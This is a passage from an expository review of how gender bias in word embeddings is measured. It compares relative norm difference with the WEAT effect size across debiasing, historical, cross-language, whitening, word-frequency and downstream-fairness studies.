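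Research on context-dependent models mostly does not use RND. Husse and Spitz (2022), in *Mind Your Bias*, list it among the older scores that are outdated or need adapting for such models, and they compare four methods that all derive from WEAT. Their results show that code can matter as much as the choice of score. When they repeated the career and family test on ELMo, an early context-dependent model, they got an effect size of 1.38, whereas the original study had reported −0.38. They trace the differences in the ELMo results to a coding error in the original study, which used character vectors instead of word vectors.

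## When does the choice of metric change the conclusion?

The choice of metric can change which debiasing method looks best and whether a method appears to help at all. The direct evidence comes from one study, which computed both the relative norm difference (RND) and the WEAT effect size d before and after debiasing. The studies discussed below, which cover change over time, differences between countries and statistical significance, didn't compare the two scores. We can tell from the formulas how the scores could disagree on those questions, but not how often they do.

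### Did debiasing work?

Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez tested four debiasing methods by computing a bias score before and after applying each one. They used the same GloVe vectors as in their test of rescaling.

- Hard Debias finds the direction that separates pairs such as *he* and *she*, then subtracts it from the neutral words.
- Double Hard Debias first subtracts a direction related to word frequency, then does the same.
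- Half-Sibling Regression predicts each neutral vector from the vectors of gender words and subtracts the prediction.
- Repulsion Attraction Neutralization changes which words are a neutral word's neighbours, while moving the word as little as possible.

In their original versions, these methods learn from different gender words and alter different neutral words. Hard Debias and Repulsion Attraction Neutralization also rescale every vector to length 1. The gender words used for learning included all 40 used for testing. Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez therefore collected 24 pairs of gender words and gave half to the debiasing methods and half to the bias scores. They ran this controlled comparison twice, once returning the rescaled vectors to their original lengths after debiasing and once rescaling all vectors to length 1 before debiasing.

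The table gives the change in each score. A negative number means that measured bias fell.

| Method | d, original lengths | RND, original lengths | d, unit length | RND, unit length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Debias | −0.429 | −0.031 | −0.429 | −0.008 |
| Double Hard Debias | −0.283 | −0.113 | −0.426 | −0.016 |
| Half-Sibling Regression | −0.166 | +0.027 | −0.005 | −0.0004 |
| Repulsion Attraction Neutralization | −0.328 | −0.038 | −0.328 | −0.010 |

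When the word vectors kept their original lengths, Hard Debias scored best on the WEAT effect size (d), but Double Hard Debias scored best by a wide margin on relative norm difference (RND). Half-Sibling Regression reduced bias as measured by d but increased it as measured by RND.

The conflict over Half-Sibling Regression disappears for unit-length vectors, but mainly because the method then barely changes either score. Vector length is still a plausible cause of the conflict. Subtracting a prediction from a neutral vector tends to shorten it, and a shorter vector's RND depends more on the difference in length between the two group vectors. This explanation remains a guess because Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez don't report those lengths.

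The disagreement over the best method is harder to remove. With unit-length vectors, Hard Debias and Double Hard Debias are practically tied on the WEAT effect size d, but RND still falls twice as much with Double Hard Debias as with Hard Debias.

The labels for d and the unstandardised WEAT score may be swapped in these figures. Before debiasing, Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez report 0.66 for d and 0.84 for the unstandardised score. Badilla and colleagues report the reverse, apparently using the same vectors and software, so one of the two papers has probably mixed up the labels.

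The main conflicts between the metrics remain even if the labels are swapped in the debiasing results too. The changes in d with original lengths then become −0.376, −0.317, −0.236 and −0.324, in the order of the table. Hard Debias still comes first, and Half-Sibling Regression still lowers d while raising RND. Only the near-tie for unit-length vectors changes, with Double Hard Debias now slightly ahead, at −0.386 against −0.376.

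The choice of gender words for testing can also change the sign of the RND result, at least for Half-Sibling Regression. When Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez gave all the methods the same word lists but let the learning and test words overlap, Half-Sibling Regression lowered RND by 0.037. When they separated the two sets, it raised RND by 0.028. The effect size d fell by 0.13 to 0.17 throughout.

The effect of Double Hard Debias on d can depend heavily on which words are treated as neutral. The method lowered d by 0.030 in its original version, which alters only 2,000 strongly gendered words, and by 0.283 in the controlled comparison with original lengths, where it alters almost the whole vocabulary. The gap between these two reductions is larger than many of the differences between methods.

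With separate learning and test words, Repulsion Attraction Neutralization lowered RND by 0.311 when its vectors stayed at length 1, but by only 0.038 when they returned to their original lengths. Nearly nine-tenths of the apparent improvement in RND therefore came from rescaling the vectors. The WEAT effect size, d, fell by about 0.33 in both cases.

These results cover one embedding and four methods, without confidence intervals. Zambrano and Bravo-Marquez also don't report the starting scores for the separated word lists, so readers can't convert the changes to percentages or tell how much bias was left. The falls of 0.113 in RND and 0.283 in d aren't directly comparable because the two measures use different scales.

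#### Removing one gender direction at a time

Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, examined how methods like Hard Debias work. They took differences such as *he* − *she* and *man* − *woman* and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these differences vary most. The first direction, or component, accounted for about 48% of the variation, and the first five for nearly 80%. They removed components from GloVe, word2vec and fastText vectors, either one at a time or cumulatively, and measured bias after each step.

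Direct bias is the average size of neutral words' projections onto a gender direction. The WEAT score here is the difference in association between two lists, without dividing by the standard deviation. Removing the first component brought direct bias close to zero in all three embeddings, but the WEAT score fell more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed.

The collapse in direct bias is less informative than it looks. If u is the component that the researcher removes, each word vector w becomes w − (w · u)u. Its projection onto u is then

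w · u − (w · u)(u · u) = 0

because u has length 1. If the same component also serves as the gender direction for measuring direct bias, the score must be zero, whether or not the word has lost its other associations with gender.

Removing the gender direction u from a word's vector doesn't necessarily reduce its WEAT association score to zero, because v_A − v_B, the difference between the two group vectors, is rarely parallel to u. Suppose a word's projection onto u is 0.15 and its dot product with v_A − v_B is 0.10. If the projection of v_A − v_B onto u is 0.40, removing u lowers the dot product by 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.06, to 0.04. Direct bias falls from 0.15 to zero, but 40% of the word's association with the gender lists remains.

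Kresin and colleagues didn't test RND. Its formula contains the same dot product with v_A − v_B, so RND would probably also show part of the association remaining, and might support the same conclusion as WEAT, that the bias was only partly removed. The lengths of the vectors would also change, so the amount remaining could differ between the two metrics.

Kresin and colleagues found that removing each additional component moved the vectors farther from their original positions, and that words gradually lost their original nearest neighbours. A researcher who keeps removing components until the WEAT score is low may damage the meanings that made the embedding useful.

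### Has bias fallen over time?

A historical study usually trains one embedding per decade and computes the same score in each. If that score is the WEAT effect size d, it can change even when the average difference between the two word lists stays the same, because it also depends on how much the words within each list vary.

In this invented example, X contains career words and Y contains family words. The gap is the mean association score of X minus that of Y, and the spread is the standard deviation within each list. The calculation uses the population standard deviation.

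| Decade | Gap | Spread within each list | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 0.060 | 0.020 | 1.66 |
| 1950s | 0.060 | 0.050 | 1.03 |
| 1990s | 0.030 | 0.010 | 1.66 |

From the 1900s to the 1950s, the WEAT effect size d falls by more than a third, although the gap between the career and family words' average gender associations stays the same. By the 1990s the gap has halved, but d is back at its 1900s value because the spread of the associations has also shrunk. For unit-length vectors, the difference between the two lists' average relative norm differences would follow the gap closely, staying level until the 1950s and then falling by about half by the 1990s.

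When a stereotype is strong, d also responds weakly to changes in it, because d can't exceed 2. With a spread of 0.020, halving the gap from 0.20 to 0.10 lowers d only from 1.96 to 1.86, which a reader could easily mistake for stability.

The spread of word scores, which is the denominator of WEAT's d, can change for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. An embedding trained on less text has noisier vectors, which scatter the scores within a list. Libraries hold far fewer books from the 1820s than from the 1980s, so noise could lower d in the early decades and hide a later decline. Noise can also weaken the cosines themselves, which affects both RND and the gap between mean scores in d's numerator, but the gap averages out much of the scatter between words.

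#### What historical studies measured

Jones, Amin and colleagues (2019), in *Stereotypical Gender Associations in Language Have Decreased Over Time*, used twenty embeddings of English-language books, one for each decade from 1800 to 2000. They took word lists for family, career, science and the arts from studies of the Implicit Association Test. For each list, they subtracted its average cosine similarity with words for women from its average cosine similarity with words for men. WEAT calculates the same average association score for each of two lists, then divides the difference between the scores by a standard deviation.

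Career and science words were closer to men, and family and arts words were closer to women. The average absolute value of the four scores fell from 0.054 in the first decade to 0.019 in the last. Random noise increases absolute values, and the early embeddings are probably the noisiest, so noise could explain some of the fall. But each score kept its stereotyped direction and moved toward zero, which noise alone wouldn't produce so consistently.

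| Words | Change per decade in association with men | Change per decade in association with women | Change in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | +0.0021 | +0.0006 | +0.0015 |
| Career | −0.0001 | +0.0016 | −0.0016 |

Only two of the four changes in the middle columns are statistically significant. Career words moved closer to women without moving away from men, and family words moved closer to men without moving away from women. Jones and colleagues interpret this pattern, which neither d nor RND could show, as each gender gaining a new role in books while keeping its old one.

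The numerator of d, the gap between career and family words, shrank by about 0.0031 per decade, or roughly 0.06 over the two centuries. Whether d also fell depends on its denominator, the spread of the individual words, which could have changed in either direction.

The gap between science and arts words shrank by about 0.0025 per decade, and arts words contributed about two-thirds of that. The trend for science words alone was not significant after Jones and colleagues corrected for testing four lists. A researcher using only a two-list score might have concluded that science had become less masculine, even though most of the change was in arts words like *poetry* and *dance*.

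Two checks support the overall decline. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with random words as a baseline, and the trends for the four real word lists were outliers. They also removed *NASA*, *Einstein* and *Shakespeare*, and the results hardly changed. The first two words could have distorted the trends, since NASA didn't exist until 1958 and Einstein was born in 1879.

Charlesworth, Caliskan and Banaji (2022), in *Historical representations of social groups across 200 years of word embeddings*, scored more than 600 traits and nearly 14,000 other words against 14 social groups, including women and men, without choosing the stereotypes in advance. They did this for every decade from 1800 to 1999. Each word's score was its average cosine with the labels for the group of interest minus its average cosine with the labels for a comparison group. They then ranked the words in each decade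 and looked at the top 10 and top 50.

At least half of a group's top traits changed from one decade to the next, but their average positivity was mostly stable. This study doesn't rely on the WEAT effect size, which can't rank single traits. RND could rank them, and for unit-length vectors the order would be nearly the same as the study's own. Switching to RND might still change the turnover figure slightly, because a trait that slips from tenth place to eleventh counts as a change.

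Neither Jones and colleagues nor Bhatia and Bhatia based their historical trends on d or RND, so their results can't show whether the two measures would have led to the same conclusion. Comparing results across the studies is only a rough substitute. Both found that gender differences in historical text had weakened, but Bhatia and Bhatia found change mainly in feminine traits, while Jones and colleagues found it in career words as well as family words. This difference needn't come from how they measured bias, because career words aren't the same as masculine traits and the studies cover different periods.

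In *Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell (2021) found a similar decline in WEAT scores computed from the subtitles of both Bollywood and Hollywood films from 1950–69, 1970–99 and 2000–20. Each score is an average over five runs, which reduces the effect of random variation in training. They describe a score that ranges from −1 to 1, whereas d ranges from −2 to 2, so their results aren't directly comparable with published effect sizes.

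### Which country or language is more biased?

Khadilkar and colleagues also found less bias in Hollywood than in Bollywood in every period. The Bollywood text is English subtitles, so the comparison also reflects the translators' word choices. Translation is an even larger problem in comparisons of many languages.

Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, used fastText embeddings for 82 languages from Wikipedia and 75 from Common Crawl. She translated lists of eight words each for men, women and every topic, taken mostly from Caliskan and colleagues' English lists. She matched each language to the country that contributed most to its Wikipedia, and compared the language's stereotypes with that country's income and individualism.

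Her main score is the WEAT difference without dividing by the standard deviation. She prefers it to d because it lets her average several stereotypes into one score and because it stays the same when the gender words and topic words swap roles.

The correlations were positive for all three stereotypes in both sources.

| Stereotype | Individualism, Wikipedia | Individualism, Common Crawl | National income, Wikipedia | National income, Common Crawl |
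|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Mathematics and liberal arts | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Science and arts | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| All three combined | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

In the Common Crawl embeddings, the score for career and family was 0.042 in English, which Napp matched to the United States, and −0.003 in Bengali, which she matched to Bangladesh. When she included individualism and income in the same regression, only individualism remained significant.

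Napp repeated the analysis with effect sizes and got the same result, which is evidence that the standard deviation doesn't drive the overall pattern. Some countries could still rank differently on d and the unstandardised score. She didn't use RND, so her results don't show whether it would give the same pattern.

An individual language's score depends on the source of the text. The combined scores from Wikipedia and Common Crawl correlated at only 0.59, and those for science and the arts at 0.42. A ranking of countries from a single source would therefore be unreliable with any of these metrics, even if the broad correlation with individualism is real.

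#### When *he* and *she* are the same word

Translation could affect the metrics differently. Bengali, for instance, uses the same pronouns for women and men. In Napp's English lists, three of the eight words on each side are pronouns (*he*, *him* and *his* for men; *she*, *her* and *hers* for women). If each pair becomes one word in translation, that word appears in both lists and cancels out of the difference. The unstandardised score then shrinks to five-eighths of what the five remaining pairs alone would give.

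Suppose the average gap would be 0.060 with eight separate pairs of gender words and a spread of 0.020 within each list. With three shared pairs, it falls to 0.0375. The effect on d depends on the role of the gender words:

- If they are X and Y, as in Napp's study, and the shared pronouns score zero on average, d falls from 1.66 to 1.21.
- If they are A and B, every career and family word's association score shrinks by the same factor, so d doesn't change.

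RND would shrink too, because the shared pronouns bring the two group vectors closer together. A language could therefore look less biased when measured by RND or the unstandardised score just because it has no word for *she*, while d with the gender words as A and B would be unaffected. Napp's check with effect sizes doesn't rule this out, because her gender words were X and Y.

But shared pronouns probably don't explain her main finding. The correlations held when she controlled for how much a language marks gender, and for continent and language family. The Bengali figure would also stay far from 0.042 after a correction, since multiplying −0.003 by eight-fifths gives about −0.005.

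Napp also scored the words for men and women separately. In more individualistic countries, words for women were less similar to career words relative to family words, but the corresponding relationship for men was not significant. The study is correlational, so it can't show that wealth or individualism causes the stereotypes.

### Is there an effect at all?

WEAT includes a significance test, so researchers often use it to decide whether an embedding contains a stereotype. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (August 2026) shows that adding one step before the test can change the answer, even for the same words in the same model.

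The step addresses anisotropy, the tendency of vectors to point in some directions more than others. The average cosine between two randomly chosen vectors is 0.997 in GPT-2, 0.192 in GloVe and 0.059 in word2vec, so almost all GPT-2 vectors look similar to one another. A few dominant directions can largely determine the cosine, so two words may seem similar for reasons that have little to do with their meaning.

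Whitening evens out the variation. The researcher takes a large sample of vectors, subtracts their average μ from each vector, then shrinks the directions in which vectors vary a lot and stretches those in which they vary little:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here x is the original vector, z is the whitened vector and Σ is the covariance matrix, which measures how the entries of the vectors vary together. Whitening makes the variation about the same in every direction. The study uses ZCA whitening, the version that keeps the vectors as close as possible to their original positions.

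The researchers ran all ten of Caliskan and colleagues' tests on seven models, for a total of 70 results. Whitening changed the significance of 22 results, with 12 losing significance and 10 gaining it. The effect sizes for the gender tests in three of the models are below, with "n.s." marking results not significant at the 0.05 level.

| Test | word2vec, before | word2vec, after | GloVe, before | GloVe, after | BERT, before | BERT, after |
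|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family | 1.89 | 1.81 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 0.99 | 1.21 |
| Mathematics and arts | 0.97 | 0.09 (n.s.) | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Science and arts | 1.14 | 0.59 (n.s.) | 1.09 | 0.94 | 0.48 (n.s.) | 1.15 |

The career test stayed significant in all three models after whitening. The science test lost significance in word2vec and gained it in BERT, so whitening reversed the answer about which of these two models associates science with men.

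Some changes in significance involve only a modest change in d. With eight words per list, d must be about 0.82 to reach the 0.05 level, so a result that dropped from 0.85 to 0.80 would lose significance. For mathematics and arts in word2vec, however, d fell almost to zero. The two losses of significance in word2vec aren't independent, because the arts lists in the two tests share seven of their eight words.

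The arts stereotypes in word2vec may have been real, even though the two gender results disappeared after whitening. The researchers checked whether whitening brought cosines closer to human ratings of word similarity. On one standard set of word pairs, the rank correlation rose from 0.263 to 0.620 in GPT-2 and from 0.477 to 0.586 in GloVe. In word2vec it fell slightly, from 0.686 to 0.661, although it rose from 0.441 to 0.469 on another set. Whitening is therefore least justified in word2vec.

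Whitening can also remove real information. If gender is one of the directions in which word vectors vary most, whitening shrinks it along with the others. A lower d might then mean either that the original score was inflated or that whitening weakened a genuine association. The researchers also acknowledge that estimating μ and Σ from a different sample of text could give different results.

They didn't test RND, but part of its behaviour follows from the formula. Subtracting the same vector μ from every word also subtracts it from the group vectors, so the distances stay the same:

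|(w − μ) − (v_A − μ)| = |w − v_A|

Whitening first centres the vectors by subtracting the mean μ, then stretches and shrinks directions. The second step changes both RND and the WEAT effect size d. Centring can change every cosine, and therefore d, but it affects RND only if the researcher rescales the vectors to unit length afterwards, as the original definition of RND requires. Two studies could therefore both use RND on the same embedding and disagree about whether centring makes a difference.

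## Which weaknesses do both metrics share?

The relative norm difference (RND) and the WEAT effect size d use the same gender words and word vectors, so neither can correct for a poor word list, an unstable embedding or the effects of word frequency. For single words, changing the gender words usually matters more than switching between similar formulas.

Most of the evidence comes from the WEAT association score. d is computed from this score, and for unit-length vectors the score nearly equals RND with the sign reversed.

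### Gender pairs and word forms

Zhang, Sneyd and Stevenson (2020), in *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings*, scored 320 occupations in the Google News vectors with each of ten gender pairs separately, such as *she* and *he* or *mother* and *father*. They compared the association score with relational inner product association and with a neighbourhood score, which is the share of a word's 100 nearest neighbours that lean toward women minus the share that lean toward men.

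The table shows how often the direction of bias stayed the same after each change. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The last four rows use the association score.

| Change | Kappa |
|---|---|
| From the association score to relational inner product association | 0.83 |
| From the association score to the neighbourhood score | 0.48 |
| From one gender pair to another | 0.45 |
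| From *she* and *he* to *She* and *He*, and likewise for the other pairs | 0.42 |
| From a singular occupation to its plural | 0.46 |
| From an occupation in lower case to one in capitals | 0.29 |

If half the occupations leaned male and half female, a kappa of 0.83 would mean that two measurements agreed on the direction for about 92% of them, and a kappa of 0.45 for about 73%. Changing the gender pair therefore reduced agreement more than switching between two formulas that both use dot products, and about as much as switching to the neighbourhood score.

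Zhang and colleagues didn't test RND, but the last four rows apply to it exactly if the vectors have unit length. With one word per gender, both group vectors then have length 1, so there is no offset. RND and the association score therefore always agree on which gender a word is closer to.

Only about a quarter of the occupations leaned toward the same gender with all ten word pairs. With *she* and *he*, *surgeon* was closer to men, but *surgeons* was closer to women.

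Longer lists reduce the problem. The ten difference vectors, such as *she* − *he*, have an average cosine of 0.5 with one another. For words that point in random directions, two differences with that cosine disagree on the direction of bias for arccos(0.5)/π of the words, or one in three. If the differences have similar lengths, the averages of two separate lists of ten pairs would have a cosine of about

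(10 × 0.5) / (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 0.91

and would disagree on only about one word in seven. That is a rough estimate, but it suggests that results for single pairs exaggerate the instability of a study with 20 words per gender.

The scores did poorly on personality traits. Zhang and colleagues took 58 words from the Bem Sex Role Inventory, including related forms such as *assertiveness*, and checked whether each word leaned toward the expected gender. For the association score, the average kappa was 0.17. It was 0.45 with the pair *mother* and *father*, 0.07 with *woman* and *man*, and −0.08 with *girl* and *boy*.

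The inventory dates from 1974, so some of its stereotypes may have weakened by the time of the news articles. That can't explain why the average kappa was still only 0.42 for 26 animal names such as *hen* and *rooster*, whose gender is part of the definition, although a few of the names, such as *lion*, can refer to either sex. Bhatia and Bhatia did find the expected difference between masculine and feminine traits with RND, but they averaged over lists of traits and gender words.

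### Where word lists come from

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word lists from 18 highly cited studies of bias. Seven of the studies reused lists from earlier bias research, and six borrowed lists from psychology or other social sciences. The reasons for choosing particular words were often unclear, and in one case Antoniak and Mimno couldn't find the full list.

Some word lists build in the association they are supposed to measure. A list for domestic work includes *mom* and *mum*, so it would be close to words for women even in text that never connects women with housework. A list for ugliness includes *fat* and *wrinkled*, which could raise the score of any group that writers often describe by weight or age.

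Antoniak and Mimno tested how much the choice of word list could matter, using embeddings trained on online reviews of romance novels and of books on history and biography. They measured how close six published lists of words for women were to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results for the romance reviews but very different ones for history and biography. A researcher asking which genre describes women more negatively could therefore find a large difference with one list and none with another.

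However, the six lists don't all represent the same idea. One contains *woman*, *girl* and *mother*, while another contains *nanny*, *librarians* and *socialite*. The experiment gives strong reason not to treat published lists as interchangeable, but it is weaker evidence about the choice between two sensible lists of pronouns and family words.

Antoniak and Mimno also tested how well pairs of word lists separate the two groups. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction from one list to the other and measured the gap between the lists' average ranks, on a scale from 0 to 1. One pair of lists for women and men scored 0.909, while another, with words such as *sororal*, *witches* and *manservant*, scored 0.375.

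When the male and female word lists barely differ in the embedding, the relative norm difference stays small, but the WEAT effect size can still be large. A large effect size therefore doesn't show that the word lists capture gender.

Resampling the word lists partly checks how much the score depends on the words chosen. For each year of their Japanese data, Sakai and colleagues repeatedly drew new lists from their topic words and gender words, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. This shows whether a few words drive the result, but not how words that were never on the lists would change it.

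### How much do scores vary between training runs?

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, trained word2vec and GloVe embeddings on Wikipedia articles and on two Reddit forums, one on science and one on history. For each of the six combinations of algorithm and text, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They used 23 gender pairs and the same three formulas as Zhang and colleagues.

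Du and colleagues measured consistency across the 32 runs with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every run gives the same scores. Most words and gender pairs scored above 0.6, which they consider acceptable, though a common guideline calls 0.5 to 0.75 only moderate. Rare words were less consistent. With word2vec on Wikipedia, 0.1% of the full vocabulary scored below 0.50, compared with 0.01% of a list of 10,000 common words.

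A regression on the consistency of individual words shows how little the formula mattered.

| Factor | Share of the variation in consistency across runs |
|---|---|
| Training algorithm | 18.0% |
| Body of text | 1.1% |
| Scoring formula | 0.4% |

These figures describe differences in reliability between words, not differences in the bias scores. An estimate from only two algorithms is also imprecise. Still, the figures give no reason to expect a new formula to make an unstable word stable.

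Du and colleagues also report that the three formulas generally failed to agree, but this matters less for the choice between RND and the association score than it seems. The association score correlated at 0.923 with relational inner product association and at 0.897 with the neighbourhood score. Their agreement measure is stricter than correlation because it can be low when two scores rise and fall together but vary by different amounts. Relational inner product association also depends on the length of a word's vector, whereas RND in its original form doesn't.

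A word list that measures a single concept in one body of text may not do so in another. Du and colleagues checked their lists with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when the items on a list vary together. They found acceptable values of at least 0.7 for the gender pairs and for most of Caliskan and colleagues' topic lists. However, the eight words on the mathematics list were consistent in the science forum but often not in the history forum, where alpha varied greatly with the algorithm and formula.

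### Common and rare words

Word vectors also reflect how often a word occurs. *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (Valentini, Sosa and colleagues, 2022) showed this by shuffling all the words in the English Wikipedia. Each word kept its frequency but lost its real neighbours, so no pair of words should have been more similar than any other. Yet the vectors of common words were still close to each other.

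A likely explanation is that common words in shuffled text appear near almost every other word, so they have similar mixtures of neighbours and training gives them similar vectors. Rare words have only a few random neighbours each, so their vectors are noisier and end up scattered.

Valentini and colleagues found the pattern with word2vec, GloVe and fastText, in all 78 combinations of training settings they tried. It also appeared when they used Euclidean distance instead of the cosine, so using RND doesn't avoid it. Rescaling the vectors to length 1 doesn't avoid it either, because the two directions in which the rescaled vectors varied most still followed frequency. Whitening would shrink those directions, but Valentini and colleagues didn't test it.

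#### What frequency does to gender scores

Words for men are usually more common than words for women. In Wikipedia, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023) computed the association score of every word in the vocabulary, using eight male and eight female words. They repeated this in five shuffled versions of Wikipedia and averaged the results. The shuffled text contained no gender associations, but common words still leaned toward men, and the lean grew with frequency. With GloVe, rare words leaned toward women.

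The same kind of shift can produce a high d if the words in X are more common than those in Y. Suppose that neither list has any real association with gender, but frequency adds 0.03 to the association scores in X and nothing to those in Y. If the standard deviation within each list is also 0.03, then

d = 0.03 / √(0.03² + 0.015²) = 0.89

which looks like a strong stereotype. The average RND of X would be about 0.03 closer to men than that of Y.

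In the other study, Valentini and colleagues randomly deleted Wikipedia sentences containing *he* until the word occurred about a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while the frequency of *she* hardly changed. Random deletion leaves the typical contexts of *he* the same, so a good metric's score should have stayed roughly constant.

GloVe changed most as *he* became rarer, with common words moving toward *she* and rare words toward *he*. For example, *war* and *battle* could score closer to women than *hostess* did, and *lioness* closer to men than *wrestler* did. In fastText, every word leaned toward women once *he* was rare enough, while in word2vec the shift affected mainly common words.

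The lowest setting is extreme, since *she* was then over 300 times as common as *he*. The first step, with a million uses of *he*, is more realistic. It made *she* about 3.4 times as common, which reverses the original imbalance. The experiment used one word per gender, and longer lists with better-matched frequencies should be less sensitive.

Valentini and colleagues recommend choosing gender lists with similar average frequencies or balancing the frequencies by duplicating documents before training. Matching every word in two long lists is difficult. A researcher can also skip the vectors and use word counts to calculate the logarithm of how many times more likely a word is to appear near words for women than near words for men. Valentini and colleagues found that this score did not clearly depend on frequency, although it leaned slightly toward men throughout. Its main drawback is that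 it counts only direct co-occurrence, so it misses associations through synonyms.

Researchers can also control for frequency afterwards. *The Male Abstraction Bias in Internet Culture and Large Language Models* (2026) studies whether words for abstract things are more masculine, and tests whether the association remains after accounting for properties such as frequency and word length. Concrete words are somewhat more common than abstract ones, so frequency could otherwise create part of the pattern.

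#### A regional correlation that came from name frequency

van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, showed how frequency can mislead a social scientist. They used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. After training one word2vec model on tweets from all the areas, they continued training a separate copy for each area on 500,000 of its own tweets. They then used WEAT's unstandardised test statistic to measure whether white names were closer than Black names to pleasant words, and averaged five runs.

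The table gives standardised regression coefficients between the WEAT score and other measures of racial attitudes or separation. The standard controls include poverty, population and education.

| Measure | No controls | Standard controls | Control for name frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Explicit bias | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
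| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All the coefficients in the first two columns of results are statistically significant, but none in the last column are. The negative signs were already a reason for caution, because they mean that areas with more racial resentment had lower WEAT scores.

Van Loon and colleagues attribute the correlations to how often Black names appear. People use positive words more often than negative ones, so rare names tend to be closer to negative words. Black names are rare on Twitter in places where few Black Americans live, which raises the WEAT score there regardless of what people write about Black people.

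The explanation fits implicit bias well, but it is weaker for segregation, where the result lost significance even though the coefficient was −0.12 with either set of controls. The study also concerns race and one algorithm, and van Loon and colleagues tested neither d nor RND. But the same problem could arise in a historical study of gender. If a newspaper starts to mention women more often, the frequencies of *she* and *her* change, and bias scores may move even if the newspaper describes women as it did before.

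### Does a lower score make an application fairer?

Researchers often use d to judge debiasing because they expect a less biased embedding to make applications fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested that expectation with word2vec and fastText. They made embeddings more or less biased by removing selected sentences before training or by moving vectors afterwards. For each version, they computed d, trained an application on the vectors and measured the application's bias.

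One application was coreference resolution, which identifies who a pronoun refers to. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", *he* refers to the physician. The test compared accuracy on sentences that match a stereotype with accuracy on the same sentences after swapping the pronouns' gender. The other application was hate speech detection in English and Spanish tweets, where the researchers compared accuracy for different targets, such as women and men.

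No relationship between d and the application's bias held across all the tests. For coreference, the correlation was moderate and positive with word2vec but not significant with fastText. English hate speech detection showed no overall relationship. When bias was measured only by how much hate speech the system caught, the correlation was positive if the researchers had moved the vectors and negative if they had removed sentences. For gender bias in Spanish, none of the correlations were positive.

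The negative result may not count against WEAT, because its word lists compared careers with family, mathematics with arts, and science with arts, while the coreference test used job titles. An embedding can associate *algebra* with men without associating *physician* with them.

In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) therefore took the words for WEAT from the application tests. They generated 45 embeddings with different amounts of bias and also computed relative negative sentiment bias (RNSB), the classifier-based score from Badilla and colleagues' comparison. The table gives the range of rank correlations for gender bias across both training algorithms.

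| Application | Word lists | WEAT effect size d | RNSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference | Job titles and pronouns from the test | 0.83 to 0.91 | 0.56 to 0.67 |
| Coreference | Standard WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.21 to 0.11 |
| Hate speech | Words from the tweets | −0.14 to 0.33 | −0.17 to 0.26 |

For coreference, the correlation depended more on the word lists than on the metric. It was strong with d and weaker with RNSB, but it disappeared with the standard lists.

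However, Katô and Miyao used the matching words both to measure bias and, in expanded form, to alter the embeddings. With the standard lists, their alterations targeted subjects such as mathematics and the arts, so they were unlikely to affect sentences about physicians. The high correlations therefore show that d can track an application's bias when someone deliberately changes the relevant associations, but not how well d would predict which of two ordinary embeddings is fairer.

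A low score doesn't guarantee that a system using the embeddings is unbiased either. Even when WEAT was zero, the coreference system's accuracy still differed by about 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. The weak results for hate speech also suggest that comparing individual word vectors can't capture whether a tweet is hateful, because that depends on the whole message.

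Newer studies of large language models also have mixed results. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes weak links between a model's internal bias and its behaviour in some studies that retrain models for a task, and stronger links in some that use prompts. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) suggests that mismatched metrics may explain earlier failures to find a link. It measured bias in the same way in the original model and in prompted tasks, and found that bias carried over from one to the other. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reports, as its title indicates, that the link is not reliable. These studies support using matching measurements for the model and the task, but they don't test whether RND or d predicts anything about an application that uses fixed word vectors.

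Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still consider WEAT a good way to describe bias in human writing. Their experiments don't test that use, because a historian comparing newspapers, for example, has no application whose errors they could check the score against.

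## Which metric should a researcher report?

In most studies, the main result should be the difference between two word lists' mean association scores, reported with an interval and not divided by the standard deviation. The relative norm difference (RND) and the WEAT effect size d are worth adding because earlier studies used them. A few extra steps give either score most of the other's advantages, which weakens the usual reasons for preferring one of them.

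### Reasons for choosing RND

RND needs only one list of neutral words, but so do the average association score and single-category WEAT. A researcher who wants to know whether a newspaper associates occupations with men would have to invent a second list to calculate d. The documentation for sweater, an R package for measuring bias, reports a very strong correlation between single-category WEAT scores and RND for 76 occupations in the Google News vectors.

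RND also gives each word its own score, which helps a researcher spot ambiguous words such as *smith* and *secretary*. WEAT computes an association score for each word too, but many studies publish only the effect size, d. Reporting the association scores as well takes almost no extra work.

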